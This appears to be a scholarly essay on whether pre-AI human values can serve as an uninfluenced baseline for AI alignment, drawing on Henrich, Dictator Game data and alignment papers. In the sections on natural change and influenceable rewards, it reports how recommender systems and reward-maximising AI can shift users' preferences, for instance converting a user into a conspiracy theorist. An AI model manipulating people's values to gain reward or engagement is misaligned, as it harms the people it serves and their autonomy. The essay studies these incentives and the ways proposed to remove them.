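Much research on AI alignment comes close to the target version without arguing for it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) complain that this research treats preferences as stable things that exist outside the AI system and that the system only has to discover. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment researchers rarely define values, let alone study the ones people already have.

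### Three meanings of "uninfluenced"

"Uninfluenced" could mean that nothing outside the person caused their values, that nobody shaped them on purpose, or that AI had no part in them.

All human values have outside causes. Kanwal and Tran draw together research on how people form preferences by acting, using tools, copying each other and answering questions. For example, more people favor a medical treatment when told the share of patients who survive than when told the equivalent share who die. A survey of pre-AI values would therefore partly create the values it recorded. This would be true even if Henrich were wrong about both the Church and markets. A child who grew up outside every institution would have no language in which to state her moral values, and they would be no purer than other people's.

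The case is harder if only deliberate shaping counts as influence. Few traders have tried to make their customers fairer to strangers, so any such effect of markets would not count. But societies without AI also shaped values on purpose, for instance through moral education and campaigns against smoking. The medieval Church shaped values both deliberately and by accident. Bishops wanted people to regard cousin marriage as incest, but by Henrich's account nobody foresaw that banning it would make later generations more trusting of strangers. If he is right, the same ban produced a medieval woman's horror of marrying her cousin, which this standard counts as influenced, and her descendants' trust in strangers, which it does not. It is hard to see why that trust should have more authority because it was accidental.

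Values held before AI are by definition free of AI's influence, even though markets and the Church shaped them, but it is unclear when that period ended. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but programs had been choosing what people saw online for years. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the selection of posts also changed the emotions people expressed. A baseline from 2021 would therefore come from a time when this kind of influence had already begun, even though ChatGPT had not yet appeared.

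### Looking for an uninfluenced level of fairness

Societies without markets can still have other institutions that influence their values, so their offers in the Dictator Game can't be treated as uninfluenced. In the 2010 study, average offers ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake. The populations near the bottom of the range bought little or none of their food, but they included the Hadza, who have their own rules about sharing meat. Nor does the lack of a market lead to one particular offer, since the Au of New Guinea made fairly high offers with hardly any market.

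Another approach is to start with the Missourians, who gave nearly half, and subtract whatever institutions added. Offers rose by 0.17 points for each percentage point of calories bought, so removing the market lowers the prediction from 47% to 30%. Removing world religion takes off about another 6 points, which leaves 24%, less than any of the fifteen populations gave. That still leaves the effects of schools, courts and villages to subtract. The calculation has no natural stopping point, because the regression compares people under different institutions and includes nobody who lives without any. The game itself also depends on an institution, money, which the players divide.

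There is no special reason to treat either 26% or 47% as the human norm. Their midpoint, 36.5%, is no less influenced than the two figures it comes from. Henrich and his colleagues were not looking for a natural level of fairness, and nothing in their results indicates one.

The two figures can still be used to measure later change. Suppose that AI assistants start advising people on how to use their money, and that ten years later the average offer is 40% both in Missouri and among the Tsimane. The Missourians would have become less generous to strangers, with their average offer down 7 points from 47%, while the Tsimane would have become more generous, with theirs up 14 points from 26%.

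AI may not have caused the whole 14-point rise, however. If the Tsimane went from buying 7% of their calories to buying 57% over the same decade, and if the 2010 correlation reflects a real effect of markets, their offers would have risen by 0.17 × 50 = 8.5 points without AI, to 34.5%. AI would then account for only 5.5 of the 14 points. Using earlier values even as a yardstick therefore requires allowing for how they would have changed without AI.

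### Natural change as a baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to make such an allowance. A recommender system chooses which videos or articles a person sees. If it is designed to keep people clicking for a long time, it can do so better by giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. The paper penalized a system for recommendations that would not have suited the user under either of two baselines. One was the user's initial tastes, which the paper calls a very crude standard because people's tastes change anyway. The other was how the user's tastes would have changed without the recommender, which it calls "natural preference shifts."

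They ask what "naturally" means here. Ideally, it would mean how a person's tastes would develop if she could take in all the available content and fully controlled the process. Since nobody can observe such a person, they substitute a user who sees random items.

They tested the idea on simulated users. Without the penalty, a system that planned ahead scored 7.49 when users judged its choices by the tastes it had given them, but −0.08 by their initial tastes and −1.09 by their natural ones. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat, lowering the first score to 5.28, but raised the other two to 6.21 and 4.57. However, the "natural" baseline excludes only the recommender's influence. Items picked at random still come from what publishers decide to make, which is mostly what sells, so a market may still have shaped a user's natural tastes.

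Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an AI system's incentive to change people. They treat preferences as "delicate," meaning that desirable preferences are hard to specify and manipulating preferences can easily do harm. Their system rates each action as if people's preferences had developed as they would under some default action, so it gains nothing by changing them. The baseline therefore depends on the default action, which the designers have to choose.

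The method makes a system safe only if preferences are also "stable," meaning that effects nobody aimed at are unlikely to be bad. The history of kinship, which Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss, gives some reason to doubt that preferences are stable. If Henrich is right about the Church, an influence can change people deeply even when nobody has an incentive to change them, though in that case the change may have been for the better.

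In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the problem becomes more general. To say that an AI system influenced someone, they write, one must answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is relative to inaction. Let *θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on be the standards by which a person judges things at successive times. A system that follows policy *π* influences the person if

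P(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂, … | *π*) ≠ P(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂, … | inaction).

The definition includes every difference, good or bad, so deciding which differences are acceptable requires a separate judgment. In the main example, an AI system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first dose of conspiracy content is worth −100 to him, but each later dose is worth 100 by his new standards. A system that adds up his satisfaction, measured by his standards at the time, gets a higher total by converting him if it expects at least three rounds.

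A system that always follows Bob's initial standards would protect him if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, it will work to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Aiming for the values a society held before AI carries the same risk for the whole society. For example, a system built in 1700 to serve the values of a slave-trading port would have helped preserve the slave trade.

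Judging a system by how people's standards would have changed naturally reduces the risk of lock-in but gives up on improving those standards beyond their natural course. A more cautious rule allows the system to act only if every self the person might become would find the result at least as good as inaction. Often only inaction passes this test. The researchers compared eight such goals and found that each either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

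Inaction is easiest to define for a single app, because researchers can give the app to some people and not to others. It is much harder to define for AI as a whole. Once employers, schools and banks use AI, even people who avoid it deal with others who use it, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to specify in practice. Inaction also leaves other influences in place. "Natural" change among the Tsimane would include the effects of loggers, missionaries and the nearest market town. Comparing AI with inaction separates its influence from these others, but can't show that the others were legitimate.

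### Endorsement, and values that fall behind

Kanwal and Tran don't want to use inaction as the standard, because doing so makes inaction look safe. They accept that AI will influence preferences and propose limits on how, including that it shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and that she should still approve of how things went when she looks back at the end.

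The history of institutions shows a weakness in judging an influence by whether people later approve of it, since they judge it by the values it gave them. People who grew up with the Church's marriage rules mostly came to think that marrying close relatives was wrong, so they would have endorsed the rules that taught them this. A clan elder of an earlier generation might have been appalled, and asking people in hindsight would not settle who was right.

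*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a similar test to real conversations with AI. Its coding rules count a change in someone's values as distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the person regrets it or feels uncomfortable and blames the AI. If the link is unclear, the coder must answer "Unknown" or "No." This avoids blaming AI for ordinary changes of mind, but it misses any influence so thorough that the person never regrets it.

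What happens if AI systems hold people to their old values instead? Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. They assume that in any social environment some values work best, and that the best values change as the environment does. At each step, people move a fraction *w* of the way toward the values that work best and a fraction *α* toward the values their AI assistant attributes to them. The assistant updates its picture of them at a rate *λ*. If the best values change at a steady speed *v*, people end up behind by

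(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) × *v*.

With the default settings, *α* and *λ* are 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, so people's values lag by 40 steps' worth of change. If the assistant had no influence, *α* would be zero and their values would lag by 20 steps' worth.

A permanent pre-AI baseline corresponds to setting *λ* to zero, so that the assistant never updates. By the same equations, people's values would then change only *w*/(*α* + *w*), or a third, as fast as the best values, and would keep falling further behind. Tomašev and colleagues also consider societies whose institutions respond to what people value. In those societies, slowing the change in people's values also slows the change in institutions.

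These results come from equations and simulations that treat the values that fit an environment as the ones worth having, so they show how a fixed baseline slows change but not whether the change would have been good. In a slave-trading port, the values that fit best might be those of a contented slave trader, and people who lagged behind local opinion might have been better than their neighbors. The researchers say that they are making no ethical claims and that resisting a society's direction is sometimes morally necessary.

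*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection to fixed values, that AI changes the meaning of the words for them. When AI systems take part in markets, the meaning of "fairness" shifts. A person might have firm views about giving money to a stranger but none about whether her software may exploit the weaknesses of a stranger's software. New surveys would not solve the problem if people still answered in the old vocabulary. *Position* (2026) argues against holding on to current values at all, and for building AI around the values people aspire to rather than the preferences they reveal. However, a Missourian may aspire to treat everyone alike and a Yasawan to stand by his kin, and institutions probably helped to form both aspirations.

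### Why a pre-AI baseline might still be worth having

A baseline can be useful even if it has been influenced. Suppose a woman writes a shopping list before she goes to the store. Her mother's cooking, her budget and years of advertising have all influenced the list, but it is still useful because the store didn't write it, and the store stands to gain from changing her mind once she is inside. Pre-AI values could be valuable for the same reason. They are free of one influence that is fast, comes from a few companies and can benefit the people who design it.

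*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a paper about machines that learn their own goals, makes this idea more precise. It gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. If both parents would give the same answer, the child can't change it by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses the career by choosing the parent. The paper calls learning "uninfluenceable" if facts outside the learner's control determine the answer. It doesn't matter what shaped the parents' opinions. A record of what people valued in 2015 fits this definition better than a survey taken today, because no AI system can change what people said then, though it may affect how we interpret it.

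There is some evidence that AI influences people quickly. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic information about the people it was talking to, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. That result also shows a limit of measuring only the amount of influence, since the measurement would be the same if the AI had spread the theories.

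The table compares AI assistants with markets and kinship institutions. Its entries are inferences from the historical evidence and from how companies provide AI, not findings from any one study.

| | Markets | Church marriage rules | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Traders want profit, and rarely aim to change anyone's morals | Bishops aimed to stop incest, but probably not to change how people treat strangers | Developers choose how a system behaves, and may profit if it changes users |
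| Speed | Weeks for some opinions, perhaps generations for habits of fairness | Generations or centuries | Minutes for some opinions, unknown for deeper values |
| Concentration | Many buyers and sellers | One Church, with uneven local enforcement | A few developers, each with a great many users |
| Chance of exit | Poor for people who buy their food | Poor, except for those who could get an exemption | Fairly good now, worse if jobs and services require AI |
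| Reversibility | Unclear, though migrants seem to adapt to new places | Low, if the effects have lasted until today | Easy to withdraw a system, perhaps hard to undo its effects |

The medieval Church is a problem for the view that AI is a unique influence on values. It applied one body of law across much of Europe, deliberately changed what people felt guilty about, and received land from people who died without heirs. If concentrated influence from a source with a stake in the outcome disqualifies values from counting as uninfluenced, it disqualifies some values held before AI too. The case for treating AI as unique is also weaker for now because it is easier to stop using a chatbot than to stop buying food or, in the year 1000, to leave the Church.

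Speed is a better reason for special caution about AI. The marriage rules spread slowly enough for people to notice bad effects, argue about them and sometimes get the rules changed. Within a day, an AI company could change how its system talks to millions of people, before anyone has studied the previous version. AI can also adjust to each user, whereas a ban on marrying third cousins was the same for everybody.

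I think this defense justifies using the old values as a yardstick, at least over years rather than generations. The comparison helps people notice a fast change and ask who benefits from it. But the defense doesn't make the old values a good target. The shopper may realize in the store that she left vegetables off her list, and she would be foolish not to buy them.

### Whether a value's history can discredit it

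If markets or bishops helped produce a value, people may wonder whether they should still hold it. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls this worry "genealogical anxiety." The worry comes from genealogical debunking arguments, which her course handout *Genealogy of Belief* (2015) defines as arguments from what caused a belief to the conclusion that it is badly supported.

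Some arguments that debunk a moral belief by explaining its origins are convincing. The Fourth Lateran Council's ban on marrying third cousins was a compromise, so a person who thinks such marriages wrong only because of the ban has learned nothing about whether they do harm. The belief that it is wrong to cheat strangers is harder to debunk by pointing to trade. Traders learned to condemn cheating partly because it hurts people, which is also a good reason to condemn it. Egeland (2022) argues in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* that debunking arguments share a simple, valid form, but whether one is sound depends on the particular causal story behind it.

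Srinivasan thinks that attacking the justification of beliefs in this way is less promising than it might seem. One difficulty is that every belief has a history, including the belief that a belief's history can discredit it. But the history can still be unsettling. A Missourian who thinks half is the fair share, and learns that she would probably think otherwise if she had grown up among the Hadza, can keep her view, but she has to suppose that she was lucky in where she grew up. A Hadza player could suppose the same.

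Other philosophers use an idea's origins to support it. Matthieu Queloz, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, describes "pragmatic genealogy," a method of telling partly fictional, partly historical stories about why people might have developed an idea such as truth or justice, to find out what it does for them. Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, traces the method to David Hume's account of property rights and names Edward Craig's work on knowledge and Bernard Williams's on truthfulness as its most prominent later examples.

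Enke's and Henrich's accounts of morality resemble such stories, although they are meant as actual history. On this reading, fairness to strangers or loyalty to a clan is justified by what it does for people, but only where they need it. If software someday handles most dealings between strangers, people might have less practical need to be fair to them, and this justification for fairness would weaken. Usefulness also depends on whom one counts, since norms of honest dealing among slave merchants were useful to the merchants but not to the people they traded.

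If people can reasonably keep a value after learning that markets produced it, they can also keep one after learning that a chatbot did. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI may now have better reasons for what she believes. She should worry if the system would have pushed her toward the same view whether or not there were good reasons for it, especially if its owner profits from her holding it. That is a reason to examine how AI changes people's values, and equally a reason to examine how advertisers and bishops do.

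### Whose values the baseline would contain

A baseline drawn from AI training text would give some people much more weight than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In the 49 nations with the necessary data, the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT answered like its people (a correlation of −0.70).

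GPT also grouped objects much as people in the Netherlands and Finland do, more by abstract category than by how the objects are used together. When the researchers asked GPT how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am," it mostly gave personal traits rather than family ties and social roles, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do.

The likely reason is that people outside WEIRD societies write less of the text that AI companies collect. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) gives the same explanation as Atari and colleagues, who note that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. Atari and colleagues tested the GPT of 2023, so their results don't show how biased the models of 2026 are. On some dimensions, GPT's answers were unlike those of any nation, including the United States, and the researchers suspect that training it to avoid offensive answers could make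 it less like people in general. So a model trained on pre-AI text is not a faithful record of the values people held before AI, even those of Americans.

The survey itself would make a better baseline. It used representative samples of adults, mostly in face-to-face interviews, and finished in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. But it recorded a few hundred answers per person, and people can agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined open-ended comments about AI from a diverse group of people and found that they defined even truthfulness, which nearly everyone seems to want, in conflicting ways. The same is probably true of "fairness". A Hadza forager and a Missourian could both call fairness important and still offer a stranger very different amounts.

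Suppose a developer has to turn such differences into one rule for dividing money. If nine-tenths of the evidence comes from places like Missouri and a tenth from places like the Tsimane villages, the average offer is about 45%, but with equal weights it is 36.5%. The developer would therefore largely decide the rule by choosing whom to ask. Tomašev and colleagues find that, in their model, building one set of values into everyone's assistant keeps pulling groups together, even if the groups hardly influence each other. A single rule could thus make Tsimane and Missourian norms more alike, even though all the evidence behind it predates AI.
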